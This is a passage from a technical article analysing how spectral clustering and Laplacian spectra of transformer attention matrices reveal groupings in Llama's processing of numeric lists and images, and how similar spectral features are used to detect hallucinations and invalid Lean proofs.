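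The weight between two items is the mean of the attention weights between their tokens. If one item has three tokens and the other has five, this is the mean of 15 weights. Adding the weights would favour items with many digits, which have more tokens to receive attention. The mean removes this advantage, but it also hides which tokens attended to which. A high value may come from digits that attend to similar digits or from commas that attend to earlier commas. Within a five-token item, the mask sets 10 of the 25 weights to zero, which lowers the item's average attention to itself.

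Averaging attention over heads keeps a single unusual head from determining the result and saves the analyst from picking one, but it also hides disagreement between heads. For example, given an orange cat, a white cat, an orange dog and a white dog, one head might link only animals of the same colour, while another links only animals of the same species, equally strongly. In the averaged matrix, the colour division and the species division have the same normalised cut. The second and third eigenvalues are also equal, so any mixture of the two divisions is a valid solution, and the answer depends on details of the software.

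Items attend to the instructions in the prompt as well as to each other, and often heavily to the prompt's first token. Wang and colleagues drop the columns for those other tokens, so the remaining weights add up to different totals in different rows. Dividing each row by its total makes every row sum to one. However, an item with 2% of its attention on the list then counts as much as one with 60%, even if the 2% is mostly noise.

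**Multiplying each row by its number of non-zero entries** corrects for early items having larger weights because they divide their attention among fewer items. Without this step, even a head that spreads its attention evenly would make the early items look like a group. In a list of four items, the link between the first two would be 0.25, and the link between the last item and any other would be 0.125. After multiplication, every link is 0.5. The paper's only description of this step is that it "rescales" the rows by the number of non-zero entries, which is interpreted here as multiplication because division would increase the imbalance.

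A rescaled value of 1 means that an item received an equal share. In the alternating list discussed earlier, where the same logit gave weights of 0.47 in the third row and 0.08 in the twenty-first, the rescaled values are 1.40 and 1.70. Some unevenness remains because a rescaled weight can reach at most 2 in the second row but 20 in the twentieth, so later items can form much stronger links. Rescaling also hides how little evidence the early rows contain. The first row is always 1, and the second reflects a choice between only two items.

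Symmetrisation averages the matrix with its transpose, giving each pair the single link that the Laplacian requires. Without a mask, this combines the attention in both directions. *Attribute Surrogates Learning and Spectral Tokens Pooling in Transformers for Few-shot Learning* (He, Liang and colleagues, 2022) clusters image patches in this way, adding the attention in the two directions between each pair. It also keeps only the links between neighbouring patches, so by design its clusters depend on layout as well as content. With a causal mask, the attention in one direction is always zero. The link is then half the later item's rescaled weight on the earlier one, and does not reflect how the earlier item would have attended to the later one.

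### Four items worked through

Suppose a prompt lists two items from group a and two from group b in the order a1, b1, a2, b2. After the averaging steps, each row sums to one. Each cell below shows the weight before and after multiplying it by the number of non-zero entries in its row.

| | to a1 | to b1 | to a2 | to b2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| from a1 | 1.0 → 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| from b1 | 0.4 → 0.8 | 0.6 → 1.2 | 0 | 0 |
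| from a2 | 0.5 → 1.5 | 0.1 → 0.3 | 0.4 → 1.2 | 0 |
| from b2 | 0.1 → 0.4 | 0.4 → 1.6 | 0.1 → 0.4 | 0.4 → 1.6 |

Symmetrisation halves the values below the diagonal and copies them above it. Leaving out the links of items with themselves gives this affinity matrix:

| | a1 | b1 | a2 | b2 | degree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a1 | – | 0.40 | 0.75 | 0.20 | 1.35 |
| b1 | 0.40 | – | 0.15 | 0.80 | 1.35 |
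| a2 | 0.75 | 0.15 | – | 0.20 | 1.10 |
| b2 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.20 | – | 1.20 |

The rescaling makes the link between b1 and b2, which belong to the same group, twice as strong as the link between a1 and b1, which belong to different groups. Without it, both links would be 0.20.

The true grouping cuts four links, with a total strength of 0.40 + 0.20 + 0.15 + 0.20 = 0.95. Group a has a volume of 2.45 and group b a volume of 2.55, so the normalised cut is 0.95/2.45 + 0.95/2.55 = 0.76. Splitting the list in the middle, into {a1, b1} and {a2, b2}, gives 1.53, and the remaining pairing, {a1, b2} and {b1, a2}, gives 1.72. Separating a single item from the other three gives between 1.28 and 1.37.

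The eigenvalues of the normalised Laplacian are 0, 0.749, 1.53 and 1.72. The second eigenvector is

$$u = (0.44,\ -0.45,\ 0.58,\ -0.52).$$

A short check shows why these numbers fit together. Since $L_{\mathrm{rw}} = I - D^{-1}W$, the average of the other items' entries, weighted by their links to item $i$, must equal $(1 - 0.749)\,u_i$. For a1, this average is

$$\frac{0.40 \times (-0.45) + 0.75 \times 0.58 + 0.20 \times (-0.52)}{1.35} \approx 0.11,$$

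which is a quarter of 0.44, as it should be. The strong link to a2 pulls the entry for a1 upwards, and the weaker links to the b items pull it down.

The first eigenvector is constant, so it does not affect the result. In the second eigenvector, items from group a have positive entries and items from group b have negative ones. K-means places one centre at 0.51 and the other at −0.48 and recovers the true groups. Scaled to the length the shortcut requires, the second eigenvector is (0.89, −0.91, 1.17, −1.05), close to the two-valued vector for the true grouping, (1.02, −0.98, 1.02, −0.98). The second eigenvalue is a lower bound on the normalised cut of any division, and the true grouping's normalised cut is only about 0.01 above it.

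The eigengap is less clear. The successive gaps are 0.75, 0.78 and 0.19. The largest gap suggests two groups, but it is only slightly larger than the first, and the second eigenvalue is not small. Someone who did not know the number of groups would have little reason to choose two over one.

### Choices that can change the answer

Each of the 32 layers in Llama-3.1-8B gives a different affinity matrix. Wang and colleagues report results both for the best layer and for layer 23 used throughout. With the pretrained model, the best layer is up to nine percentage points more accurate. Finding the best layer requires the true labels, which someone with unsorted data does not have. Choosing the best of many layers can also produce agreement with the true labels by chance. Because cluster labels are interchangeable, random labels for ten items in two groups match the true ones for 62% of the items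 on average. The best of 32 independent sets of random labels would match at least eight of the ten items in more than 97% of cases. Real layers are not independent, and chance agreement is lower on longer lists, but the accuracy of a layer chosen afterwards on each list would still need to be compared with this kind of baseline. Using a fixed layer chosen on other data avoids the problem.

An analyst can average all attention heads, as Wang and colleagues do, or select some of them. Selecting heads can reveal a pattern that averaging obscures, but searching the model's 1,024 heads gives far more opportunities for a match by chance than searching its 32 layers.

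Wang and colleagues use `SpectralClustering` from the Python library scikit-learn, where the number of clusters is a setting that defaults to eight. Their paper does not explain how they set it. Some of their results on lists with two groups are nearly perfect, which would be impossible with eight clusters, so they presumably supplied the true number. That is fair in a comparison with the model's own answers, since the prompt also tells the model how many clusters to find. But it means the experiment tests whether attention reveals which items belong together, not how many groups there are. For He and colleagues, who cluster image patches, there is no true number to supply, so they choose one, reducing 784 patches to 392 clusters and then to 196.

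An item's link with itself doesn't affect the plain Laplacian, as von Luxburg points out, but it adds to the item's degree in the normalised one if the analyst keeps it. In the example, keeping these self-links lowers the normalised cut from 0.76 to 0.38 for the true grouping and from 1.32 to 0.60 for splitting off b2 alone. The true grouping still has the lower cut, but self-links can matter for groups of one, which are possible in the lists that Wang and colleagues generate. Without self-links, splitting off a single item cuts all of its links, so the normalised cut is always above 1 and almost any other reasonable division looks better.

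Von Luxburg also warns that results can be quite sensitive to which links the graph includes, and she suggests keeping only each item's nearest neighbours as a first choice. Wang and colleagues instead keep every link. The k-means step adds a little randomness, because its result can depend on where the centres start. By default, scikit-learn runs it ten times and keeps the best result.

The algorithm always returns the requested number of groups, even if the data contain none. If each of the four items in the example spread its attention evenly, all links would be 0.5 and all seven divisions would have the same normalised cut, 1.33, but the algorithm would still return one of them. Clusters are therefore evidence of structure only if they pass a further test, such as agreeing with labels not used in the analysis or having a clearly lower normalised cut than the same procedure gives for lists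 without groups.

The algorithm also does not test whether its input measures similarity. With a ready-made affinity matrix, scikit-learn treats larger values as greater similarity. Its documentation says that the functions used to build such a matrix should produce similarity scores, but that the program does not check this. The documentation for the related function *sklearn.cluster.spectral_clustering* also requires the matrix to be symmetric. Attention weights are symmetric after preparation, whether they link similar items or, like those of the adjective-to-noun head, items that merely go together.

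### Clustering heads instead of tokens

Some papers cluster attention heads rather than tokens or list items. Guan, Leng and Li (2020), in *How Far Does BERT Look At*, grouped the 384 heads of BERT-large by the patterns in their attention maps. For each head, they averaged the attention over 1,000 text samples and summarised it in 21 numbers: the shares that go to the token itself, to tokens in 16 ranges of distance, and to four kinds of token that often attract attention (two of BERT's special markers, the comma and the full stop). They then clustered these summaries with ordinary k-means, without a Laplacian.

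The result was four types of head. Dense heads spread their attention widely, diagonal heads concentrate on nearby tokens, vertical heads concentrate on the markers and punctuation, and mixed heads combine the dense and vertical patterns. Removing all diagonal heads reduced BERT's question-answering accuracy from 82.85% to 4.59%, while removing all vertical heads reduced it only to 81.42%.

Guan and colleagues chose four clusters by looking at a two-dimensional plot of the heads. When they repeated the clustering on random halves of the data, over 95% of the heads stayed in the same cluster. Three or five clusters were also stable, but they preferred four because people can interpret those clusters.

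Two heads of the same type may attend to entirely different words, since the summaries record only distance and punctuation. The types therefore can't show which tokens a model treats as alike. They can help with choosing heads for token clustering, because the patterns of diagonal and vertical heads are the most likely to come from position or punctuation. In BERT-large, the middle layers contain many mixed heads, so an average over all heads in such a layer would include strong attention to markers and punctuation along with any links between similar words.

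## Clusters in a language model's attention to lists of numbers

Wang and colleagues tested this procedure on lists of numbers they had generated, so they knew the correct grouping of every list. They released the results as a preprint in October 2025, and their laboratory's page lists no conference or journal version. In the main result, spectral clustering of attention from the best layer put 85% of the points in the right group, compared with 74% for the model's own answers. If that holds up, the attention matrix contains more information about the groups than the model's answers do.

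### The lists and the task

Each list contains 10 to 50 points, and each point has one, two or three coordinates. Every setting has 100 lists. The prompt gives the points as text and the number of groups to find, and the model answers with a label for each point. The accuracy figures for attention all come from lists with two groups and from one model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has 32 layers. Meta trained it first on general text and then to follow instructions, and released it in 2024.

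The points scatter around the centre of their group according to Student's t-distribution. At distance $x$ from the centre, the density of this distribution is proportional to

$$\left(1 + \frac{x^2}{\nu}\right)^{-(\nu+1)/2}.$$

The degrees of freedom, $\nu$, set how fast the density falls. At $\nu = 100$ the distribution is almost the same as the normal distribution, or bell curve. At low values of $\nu$ it has heavy tails, so points very far from the centre turn up regularly. About 6% of values lie more than ten units from the centre when $\nu = 1$, about 1% when $\nu = 2$ and about 0.02% when $\nu = 5$. A one-dimensional list of 30 points with $\nu = 1$ therefore contains about two such values on average, while a normal distribution with a standard deviation of one practically never produces one.

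Outliers like these are a problem for k-means, which minimizes the sum of squared distances between points and the mean of their group. Suppose one group has 15 points at 0, and the other has 14 points at 6 and one at 200. The true grouping has a sum of about 35,100, because the outlier pulls its group's mean far from the other members. Putting the outlier in its own group and merging the rest reduces the sum to about 261. K-means therefore favors this grouping, even though it is right for only 16 of the 30 points. Heavy tails thus test whether a method can recover groups despite a few extreme values.

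Accuracy here means the share of points in the right group after matching the labels to the true groups in the way that gives the highest score. With two groups, it can't fall below 50%. Random labels would score about 58% on average if the lengths of the lists are spread evenly between 10 and 50. The groups can also be very unequal, with as little as a single point in one of them. If all proportions between the two groups are equally likely, a method that puts every point in one group scores 75% on average. The published table of attention results includes neither baseline. Scores around 70% are therefore hard to interpret, even though they are well above 50%.

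### Blocks in the plots

The attention matrix for a prompt and its answer has three parts with non-zero weights. In the input-input part, points attend to earlier points. In the output-input part, the generated labels attend to the points, and in the output-output part, they attend to earlier labels. The causal mask sets the remaining part to zero, since every point comes before every label. Spectral clustering uses only the input-input part.

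Most of the middle layers show blocks that match the true groups. The last layers instead show vertical lines and slashes. A vertical line indicates an attention sink, while a slash means that tokens attend to the position a fixed distance before them. Neither pattern depends on which points belong together.

Wang and colleagues plot the logarithm of the attention weights to make the patterns easier to see. On this scale, weights of 0.001 and 0.003 look as different as weights of 0.1 and 0.3, so a vivid block may involve only a small share of a layer's attention. The clearest plots come from normally distributed groups, without heavy tails. The paper's main picture shows layer 15, but its fixed-layer accuracy figures come from layer 23 (counting from 0). Only the accuracy figures show how much of the grouping an algorithm recovers from the weights.

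### Testing the headline

The table gives the percent accuracy before any training on clustering tasks. "Best layer" is the layer with the highest accuracy, and "answers" are the labels the model writes. The standard errors are one or two percentage points.

| Coordinates | Source of groups | ν = 1 | 1.25 | 1.5 | 1.75 | 2 | 5 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | best layer | 68 | 70 | 73 | 73 | 71 | 79 | 79 |
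| 1 | layer 23 | 68 | 68 | 72 | 73 | 71 | 79 | 79 |
| 1 | answers | 69 | 69 | 72 | 70 | 72 | 74 | 77 |
| 2 | best layer | 75 | 76 | 79 | 78 | 81 | 82 | 88 |
| 2 | layer 23 | 71 | 74 | 73 | 76 | 78 | 80 | 87 |
| 2 | answers | 69 | 68 | 69 | 71 | 69 | 74 | 75 |
| 3 | best layer | 77 | 79 | 78 | 80 | 83 | 85 | 88 |
| 3 | layer 23 | 68 | 71 | 73 | 74 | 76 | 81 | 85 |
| 3 | answers | 64 | 65 | 66 | 67 | 69 | 70 | 71 |

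The headline figures match the last column, $\nu = 100$, where the groups are almost normally distributed. Averaged over one, two and three coordinates, the best layer scores 85% there and the model's answers score 74%. With the heaviest tails, the best layer averages 73%, layer 23 averages 69% and the answers average 67%. The difference between layer 23 and the answers is only about twice its standard error. Over all 21 settings, the averages are 78% for the best layer, 75% for layer 23 and 70% for the answers. Attention in layer 23 therefore does better than the answers overall, but by about half the headline margin.

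The researchers chose the best layer using the true labels, which inflates its accuracy by an amount that depends on how often they made the choice. If they had picked a new layer for each list, the best of 32 would have beaten any fixed layer through luck alone. But in one dimension, the best layer and layer 23 have the same accuracy in five of the seven columns, which would be very unlikely with a separate choice for each list. The researchers therefore seem to have chosen one layer per setting, based on the average over its 100 lists. If the 32 layers were equally good and their errors were independent, the best would beat a typical one by two to four points through luck. In three dimensions with the heaviest tails, the best layer's advantage over layer 23 is larger than this, at nine points for $\nu = 1$. Some other layer probably separates those groups better than layer 23, so an analyst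 who uses one layer for all kinds of data will miss part of the pattern. The figures for layer 23 are also somewhat too high if the researchers chose that layer on these same lists.

Accuracy also varies widely between lists. A standard error of two points over 100 lists implies a standard deviation of roughly 20 points. In two and three dimensions at $\nu = 100$, the best layer averages 88%, and because accuracy has to lie between 50% and 100%, a spread of 20 points is close to the largest possible. Attention from one layer must therefore separate many lists almost perfectly and others hardly better than chance, rather than putting 12% of the points in the wrong group on a typical list. This is awkward for someone who wants to use attention as a clustering tool, because they can't tell from the average which kind of list they have.

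### K-means on the numbers themselves

K-means can also cluster the coordinates directly, and its accuracy shows how difficult the lists are to cluster. Wang and colleagues report that accuracy for two groups in three dimensions, in a test of whether the order of the points affects the result.

| | ν = 1 | ν = 2 | ν = 5 | ν = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K-means on the coordinates | 75 | 95 | 99 | 99 |
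| GPT-4o, answers | 83 | 95 | 97 | 98 |
| Llama attention, best layer | 77 | 83 | 85 | 88 |
| Llama attention, layer 23 | 68 | 76 | 81 | 85 |

The first two rows may come from different lists than the last two. A version of Llama with extra training on clustering appears in both sets of results, so its scores can be compared. Its answers score 92, 97, 98 and 99% in the order test and 96, 98, 99 and 100% in the attention experiment, a difference of about four points at $\nu = 1$ and one point elsewhere. The best layer's two-point lead over k-means at $\nu = 1$ could therefore be due to differences between the tests, but k-means leads by 11 to 14 points in the other columns, which is far too much to explain that way.

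Attention clustering is therefore competitive with the same model's answers, but in these settings it is much worse than an ordinary algorithm run directly on the numbers. The model may still have learned an imprecise form of similarity, but the match between blocks and groups is limited evidence for it. When the groups lie so far apart that k-means gets 99% of the points right, almost any rough measure of numerical closeness, such as shared leading digits, would get most of them right too. A stronger test would use groups that simple distance can't separate.

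GPT-4o scored 83% at $\nu = 1$, eight points higher than k-means on the same test. Its answers seem less vulnerable to extreme values. OpenAI has not released the model's weights, so outside researchers can't check whether its attention contains matching blocks.

### Groups in attention and groups in the answer

Llama's answers get worse as the number of coordinates grows. Averaged over the seven values of $\nu$, their accuracy is 72% in one dimension, 71% in two and 67% in three. The data do not become harder, because the version of Llama with extra training improves with each added coordinate, and attention from layer 23 also does better in two and three dimensions than in one. The untuned model's difficulty therefore probably comes at least partly from the task of answering. It has to read a longer text, keep to the requested number of groups and list the labels in the same order as the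 points. It could fail at any of these steps even if it had useful information about which points belong together.

The other explanation is that part of the headline 11-point advantage may come from spectral clustering, which combines all the links in the matrix and can therefore recover groups from links that are individually unreliable. Suppose links within a group are stronger than links between groups by an average of one standard deviation of the noise. Comparing one link of each kind will then identify a given point's group 76% of the time. Comparing the point's average link to the 14 other members of its own group with its average link to the 15 members of the other group raises this to over 99%. The algorithm has a harder task because it must also discover the groups, but it benefits from the same averaging. The experiment doesn't show that the model carries out a comparable computation,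 so the model may never combine these weak similarities into groups.

Distinguishing these explanations requires measuring how often the attention clusters and the model's answers group the same points together, which can't be determined from the accuracy figures. If one grouping is right for 85% of the points and the other for 74%, they could agree on anywhere from 59% to 89% of the points. At 89%, the answers would contain all of the attention clusters' errors plus some others. If the errors were unrelated, agreement would be about 67%, and the two groupings would be similar mainly because both resemble the correct one. An analyst could also look only at the points that attention puts in the wrong group. If the model's answers contain the same mistakes, that is much better evidence of a connection than a similar overall score, although it would not prove that one causes the other.

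### What fine-tuning changes

Wang and colleagues then fine-tuned Llama, meaning they trained it further, on clustering tasks with correct labels, using lists with $\nu$ equal to 1, 2, 5 and 100. They used the ordinary next-token prediction objective and LoRA, which leaves the original weights fixed and trains small additional matrices. Afterwards, the blocks among the points were stronger, and new blocks appeared in the rows of the output labels.

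The blocks among the points are the relevant ones for studying similarity between data. The blocks among the labels could have a simpler source, because all labels of one group are the same token. A duplicate-token head, which attends to earlier copies of the current token, will link them without comparing any data points.

The next table gives the accuracy before and after fine-tuning, averaged over the seven values of $\nu$.

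| Coordinates | Layer 23 | Best layer | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73 → 72 | 73 → 74 | 72 → 89 |
| 2 | 77 → 83 | 80 → 87 | 71 → 95 |
| 3 | 75 → 90 | 81 → 93 | 67 → 98 |

After fine-tuning, the model's answers are more accurate than attention clustering in every setting. In three dimensions, both improve greatly, which is consistent with fine-tuning having taught the model a better similarity function that its attention weights reflect. At $\nu = 1$, clustering the attention from the best layer reaches 90% accuracy, well above the 75% of k-means in the order test, so the sharper attention blocks are also fairly robust to outliers.

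In one dimension, however, fine-tuning improves the model's answers by 17 percentage points without making the groups easier to recover from attention among the points. At $\nu = 100$, the fine-tuned model labels 94% of the points correctly. Clustering by attention still gives 79% accuracy in the best layer, and accuracy in layer 23 falls from 79% to 75%. The improvement may lie in a few heads that the average over 32 heads hides, in the attention from labels to points, or in the feed-forward parts of the layers. In any of these cases, the strength of the attention blocks is a poor guide to how well the model can group the items.

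*Leaner Transformers Can Easily Learn to Cluster* (Park, Clarkson and colleagues, 2026) shows one way this can happen in a much smaller transformer, which carries out k-means exactly, one round per layer. The input is the points and a set of initial centres, each with an index written in binary. In every layer, the points first attend to the centres, with logits that fall with squared distance, and each point copies the index of the nearest one. The centres then attend to the points and move to the mean of those with their index. Because each point gets its group from a centre, points in the same group don't need to attend to each other, and the attention among the points could lack blocks. Unlike a language model, this network is given the initial centres, and its attention puts all the weight on the nearest match. But it proves that a transformer can group points perfectly without comparing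 them with each other. In a language model, an early point of each group or the labels already written might take the place of the centres.

Park and colleagues also trained one-layer versions of such networks on randomly generated clustering tasks to optimize a smoothed form of the k-means objective. Training for clustering can thus teach a network a procedure as well as a better measure of similarity. One possible reading of the one-dimensional results is that Llama's answers improved because it applied a better procedure to much the same similarities.

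Wang and colleagues also tested the fine-tuned model's answers on lists from a lognormal distribution, which is skewed and has a long tail on one side. The model scored higher than k-means in eight of nine combinations of dimension and number of groups, although many of the differences are within the margin of error. The exception was two groups in three dimensions, where k-means reached 98% and the model 94%. Since the training lists contained only t-distributed data, the skill carries over to groups with another shape.

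In the order test, the researchers shuffled each list in five ways and measured how much the accuracy varied. At $\nu = 1$, the standard deviation was 8 points for GPT-4o and 4 points for the fine-tuned Llama, which is no more than for k-means on the same data. Training on several shuffled copies of each list lowered it to 3. For nearly normal groups, the standard deviation was one point or less for every method. These models' answers therefore depend only moderately on the order of the points.

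### Attention between images

A version of the experiment with photographs used a model that accepts images and is built on a Qwen language model. A separate vision network turns each image into vectors, which enter the language model as tokens. The researchers kept the vision network fixed and fine-tuned the language model on 192,000 lists of 10 to 30 images, where images of the same class formed a group. They then tested it on classes it had not seen in training.

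Plots from the fine-tuned model show blocks of attention in the middle layers that roughly match the classes. Wang and colleagues describe the patterns as more complicated than those for numbers, which they attribute to the richer content of photographs. Some images also receive much more attention than others in their group, and they call these images representative of the group. If they are right, each group has a few typical members to which the rest are compared, like the centres in k-means, and a table of similarities would lack this structure. But an image can also receive more attention because its keys are long or because it comes early in the list. Wang and colleagues give no measure of how representative an image is, so their interpretation rests on the plots.

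The images are weaker evidence of a learned similarity than the numbers are. The attention evidence consists only of plots of the fine-tuned model, with no accuracy figures for spectral clustering. The vision network's output also already placed images of the same class close together before the language model received it, so some of the blocks may simply reflect that closeness. K-means on this output alone put 89% of the images in the right group when there were two groups and 79% when there were four, compared with 98% and 92% for the fine-tuned model.

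The same model did worse than k-means on pictures unlike its training photographs, scoring 82% against 94% on plant leaves and 79% against 86% on satellite images. Wang and colleagues present these results as successful generalisation, and the scores are well above chance. But they also mean that fine-tuning taught the model a measure of similarity that works best for everyday photographs of objects, and that plain distance between the original vectors worked better on the other images. Wang and colleagues also trained models to group the same images by colour, shape or another criterion named in the prompt.

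### Missing controls and later work

The most important missing control is a network with the same architecture and random weights. Such a network may already produce some blocks, because numbers close in value often share tokens. If the untrained network's attention scored 80% on these lists, a score of 85% after training would be weak evidence of learning. The attention results also come from an instruction-trained model, so they cannot establish the paper's conclusion that the blocks arose during pretraining. Testing the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, which Meta also released, would show whether the blocks were present before instruction training.

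The second gap is that the shuffling test covers the answers but not the attention clusters, although the layout of a prompt would probably show most clearly in attention. Repeating the spectral clustering on the same five orders would show whether the attention links stay with the same points when their order changes. There are also no accuracy figures for attention from any other model family. The image plots come from a Qwen-based model, but it had been trained to produce the correct groups.

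No one appears to have independently replicated the attention result. Ranatunga, Goulart and Papalexakis (2026), in *Can a Vision-Language Model Tune Clustering In Context?*, cite the study as evidence that such models can cluster data, but take a different approach because they consider groupings produced directly by a model hard to interpret. They cluster the points with k-means and ask a Qwen model to judge plots of the result. When the data had clear groups, even overlapping ones, the model's choice between two plots almost always agreed with a standard measure of cluster quality. It did considerably worse on data without an obvious grouping.

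*CLUBench* (2026), a comparison of clustering methods, tested language models on clustering six small sets of tabular data. The models did better than the traditional methods on three sets, but spectral clustering, applied to the data rather than to a model's attention, had the best average result. The comparison supports the claim that language models can group numerical data from a prompt, but it does not show whether the groups are visible in their attention.

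## What the spectrum of an attention graph can and cannot detect

Some researchers summarize an attention graph in a few numbers rather than using it for spectral clustering. They compute these numbers mostly from the eigenvalues of the graph's Laplacian (its spectrum) and use them to predict whether an answer is wrong or a proof is valid. Some of these numbers are also relevant to learned similarity, because they measure how easily the graph splits or whether tokens that attend to each other have similar hidden states.

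### Connectivity, smoothness and entropy

The second-smallest eigenvalue of the Laplacian, $\lambda_2$, measures how well connected a graph is. For two groups of $m$ tokens, with links of strength $w$ within groups and weaker links of strength $b$ between them, the plain Laplacian has $\lambda_2 = 2mb$.

Since $w$ is missing from this formula, a low $\lambda_2$ doesn't prove that there are groups. Two pairs of tokens with $w = 0.4$ and $b = 0.05$ have $\lambda_2 = 0.2$, but so do four tokens that are all linked with strength 0.05 and form no groups. This can happen when tokens attend mainly to themselves, because the plain Laplacian ignores self-links. The normalised Laplacian separates the two cases, with $\lambda_2 = 0.4$ for the two pairs and 1.33 for the four equally linked tokens.

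The Dirichlet energy brings in the hidden states. It is the sum behind spectral clustering, with a token's hidden state $h_i$ in place of the single number $f_i$:

$$E = \sum_{i<j} w_{ij}\,|h_i - h_j|^2 = \operatorname{tr}(H^{\top} L H),$$

where the rows of $H$ are the hidden states. The energy is low when strongly linked tokens have similar hidden states. Suppose that in the two pairs above, both tokens of the first pair have the hidden state (1, 0) and both tokens of the second have (0, 1). Only the four weak links then join different hidden states, and the energy is 4 × 0.05 × 2 = 0.4. If each pair instead has one token with (1, 0) and one with (0, 1), both strong links join different hidden states, and the energy rises to 1.8.

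Doubling the length of every hidden state quadruples the energy, so raw energies from different layers are hard to compare. Smoothness corrects for this by dividing the energy by the maximum possible for hidden states of the same total length, then subtracting the result from 1. The first arrangement has a smoothness of 0.89 and the second has 0.50.

The Dirichlet energy can reveal strong links between dissimilar tokens, which clustering misses. In the adjective-to-noun head, for example, the clusters paired "red" with "car" and "old" with "house". These two strong links contribute 6.6 to the energy, whereas links of the same strength between the two adjectives and between the two nouns would have contributed only 1.7. Low energy is weaker evidence that attention follows similarity, because attention itself mixes information between tokens and can make their hidden states more alike.

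For spectral entropy, one writes the hidden states as combinations of the Laplacian's eigenvectors. If $p_m$ is the share of their total squared length that falls on eigenvector $m$, the entropy is

$$-\sum_m p_m \log p_m.$$

The entropy is low when a few eigenvectors account for almost all of the total, whichever eigenvectors those are. In the first arrangement above, half the total falls on the constant eigenvector and half on the one that separates the two pairs, so the entropy is $\log 2 \approx 0.69$. The second arrangement can have the same entropy, with the other half on an eigenvector that separates the members of each pair. The high-frequency share, which is the fraction of the total that falls on the upper half of the eigenvalues, distinguishes them because it is 0 in the first arrangement and 0.5 in the second.

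### Predicting wrong answers

Language models sometimes hallucinate, producing fluent statements that are false or have no basis in the source text. In *Hallucination Detection in LLMs Using Spectral Features of Attention Maps*, Binkowski, Janiak and colleagues (2025) suspected that hallucinations occur alongside a bottleneck in the flow of information between tokens, and that Laplacian eigenvalues would reveal the bottleneck.

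Their method, LapEigvals, does not symmetrise the attention matrix. For each head, it subtracts the attention matrix from a diagonal matrix that holds the average attention each token receives from itself and later tokens. The result is triangular, so its eigenvalues are the diagonal entries:

$$\lambda_i = \frac{1}{n-i+1}\sum_{j \ge i} a_{ji} - a_{ii}.$$

For the three-token attention matrix worked out earlier, the eigenvalues are about −0.35, −0.24 and 0. The Laplacian of a symmetric graph never has negative eigenvalues. These eigenvalues do not measure connectivity, because they depend only on how much attention each token receives in total and how much it gives itself. For example, suppose the third item of a list attends to the first and the fourth attends to the second. If the third and fourth swap targets, with the same weights, the groups change but the eigenvalues stay the same.

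The researchers tested LapEigvals, a supervised method, on three models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. The models answered questions from six datasets, and the researchers used GPT-4o-mini to label each answer right or wrong. They then took the largest 5 to 100 eigenvalues from every head in every layer, compressed them to 512 numbers, and trained a simple classifier (logistic regression) to predict the labels from those numbers.

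Performance is measured by AUROC, the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen wrong answer a higher score than a randomly chosen right one. Chance is 0.5 and perfect detection is 1. LapEigvals reached 0.69 to 0.89 and beat the other attention-based methods in 14 of the 18 combinations of model and dataset. In 13 of those 14, the margin was 0.05 or less. One of the other methods used only each token's attention to itself. An older attention score that needs no labels stayed close to chance, at 0.49 to 0.59.

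The signal extends beyond the intermediate layers, where the blocks appear. Classifiers that used all layers did better than those that used the best single layer, and later layers generally did better than earlier ones. Because the classifiers learn from the labels how much to weight each head, and in which direction, the results show that attention contains information about errors, but not that wrong answers share a particular spectrum. In their ablations, Binkowski and colleagues varied the number of eigenvalues, the layers, the randomness of the answers, the dataset and the prompt, but they never held answer length fixed.

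### Valid and invalid proofs

Noël (2026), in *Geometry of Reason*, used symmetrised attention graphs to tell valid mathematical proofs from invalid ones. The 454 proofs were of competition problems and were written in Lean, a formal language whose proofs a program can check. People wrote the 154 valid proofs, and language models wrote the 300 invalid ones. Noël ran the proofs through seven models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. For each layer, Noël averaged the symmetrised attention over all heads and computed connectivity, smoothness, entropy and the high-frequency share. The classifier compares one of these numbers, from one layer, with a threshold.

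The method has no trained weights, but it needs labels to choose which number and layer to use, where to set the threshold, and which side of it counts as valid. When Noël made these choices on one part of the data and tested them on another, accuracy was 82.8 to 85.9%, compared with about 57% for calling every proof invalid. Valid proofs typically had a smaller high-frequency share, meaning that hidden states varied less between strongly linked tokens.

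Because people wrote the valid proofs and models wrote the invalid ones, the classifier could have learned to recognise the author. Noël therefore corrupted 40 of the human proofs by deleting steps or inserting the wrong lemmas. In the last layer of Llama-3.2-1B, this raised the average high-frequency share from 0.331 to 0.378. The difference is 1.1 standard deviations, compared with 3.0 for the same model's best measure in the main experiment, so authorship may account for much of the main effect. Deleting steps also shortens a proof, so length may explain some of the remaining difference. Smoothness fell in the last layer but rose in layer 6, so the direction of the change depends on the layer. A second control compared 16 sound and 16 faulty proofs, all written by models, and only $\lambda_2$ differed significantly.

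The labels are a further problem. When the spectral score classified a proof as valid but Lean had rejected it, Noël inspected the proof and often changed its label to valid, on the grounds that the rejection was for technical reasons such as a time limit. This affected 33 to 51 proofs per model. In an audit of 51 such proofs, two raters found 37% valid apart from minor flaws and 28% rejected because of missing imports or similar problems, but 14% were incomplete. Correcting only the labels that disagree with the score in this direction makes the score look more accurate, and the headline accuracies of up to 95.6% use the corrected labels.

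Proof search provides better evidence, because a single model writes all the candidates. Llama-3.1-8B made 16 attempts at each problem, and choosing the attempt with the lowest high-frequency share gave a correct proof 34.2% of the time, compared with 22.4% for choosing at random and 29.8% for choosing the attempt to which the model assigned the highest probability. The signal was weaker for solutions in ordinary language, where the best threshold classified 68.4% of a balanced sample correctly.

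The direction of the effect also varies between models and tasks. *A Graph Signal Processing Framework for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Noël, 2025) found that factually false statements raised the last layer's $\lambda_2$ slightly in three GPT-2 models, for example from 0.77 to 0.81. They lowered it from 0.76 to 0.73 in Llama-3.2-1B and from 0.80 to 0.20 in Qwen2.5-7B. False statements also had higher spectral entropy than true ones, while in the later work valid proofs had higher entropy than invalid ones. The 2025 paper reports 88.75% accuracy for a detector based on $\lambda_2$, but on only 80 statements and with a threshold tuned separately for each subject area.

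The 2025 paper's connectivity values ($\lambda_2$) for GPT-2, which range from 0.76 to 0.83, also can't come from the formula it gives. In a causal model, no other token attends to the last one, so after symmetrisation the last token's links to other tokens add up to at most one half. For $n$ tokens, this limits the plain Laplacian's $\lambda_2$ to $n/(2n-2)$, which is 0.75 for three tokens and 0.51 for fifty. The software may have used a normalised Laplacian instead.

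### The direction of information flow

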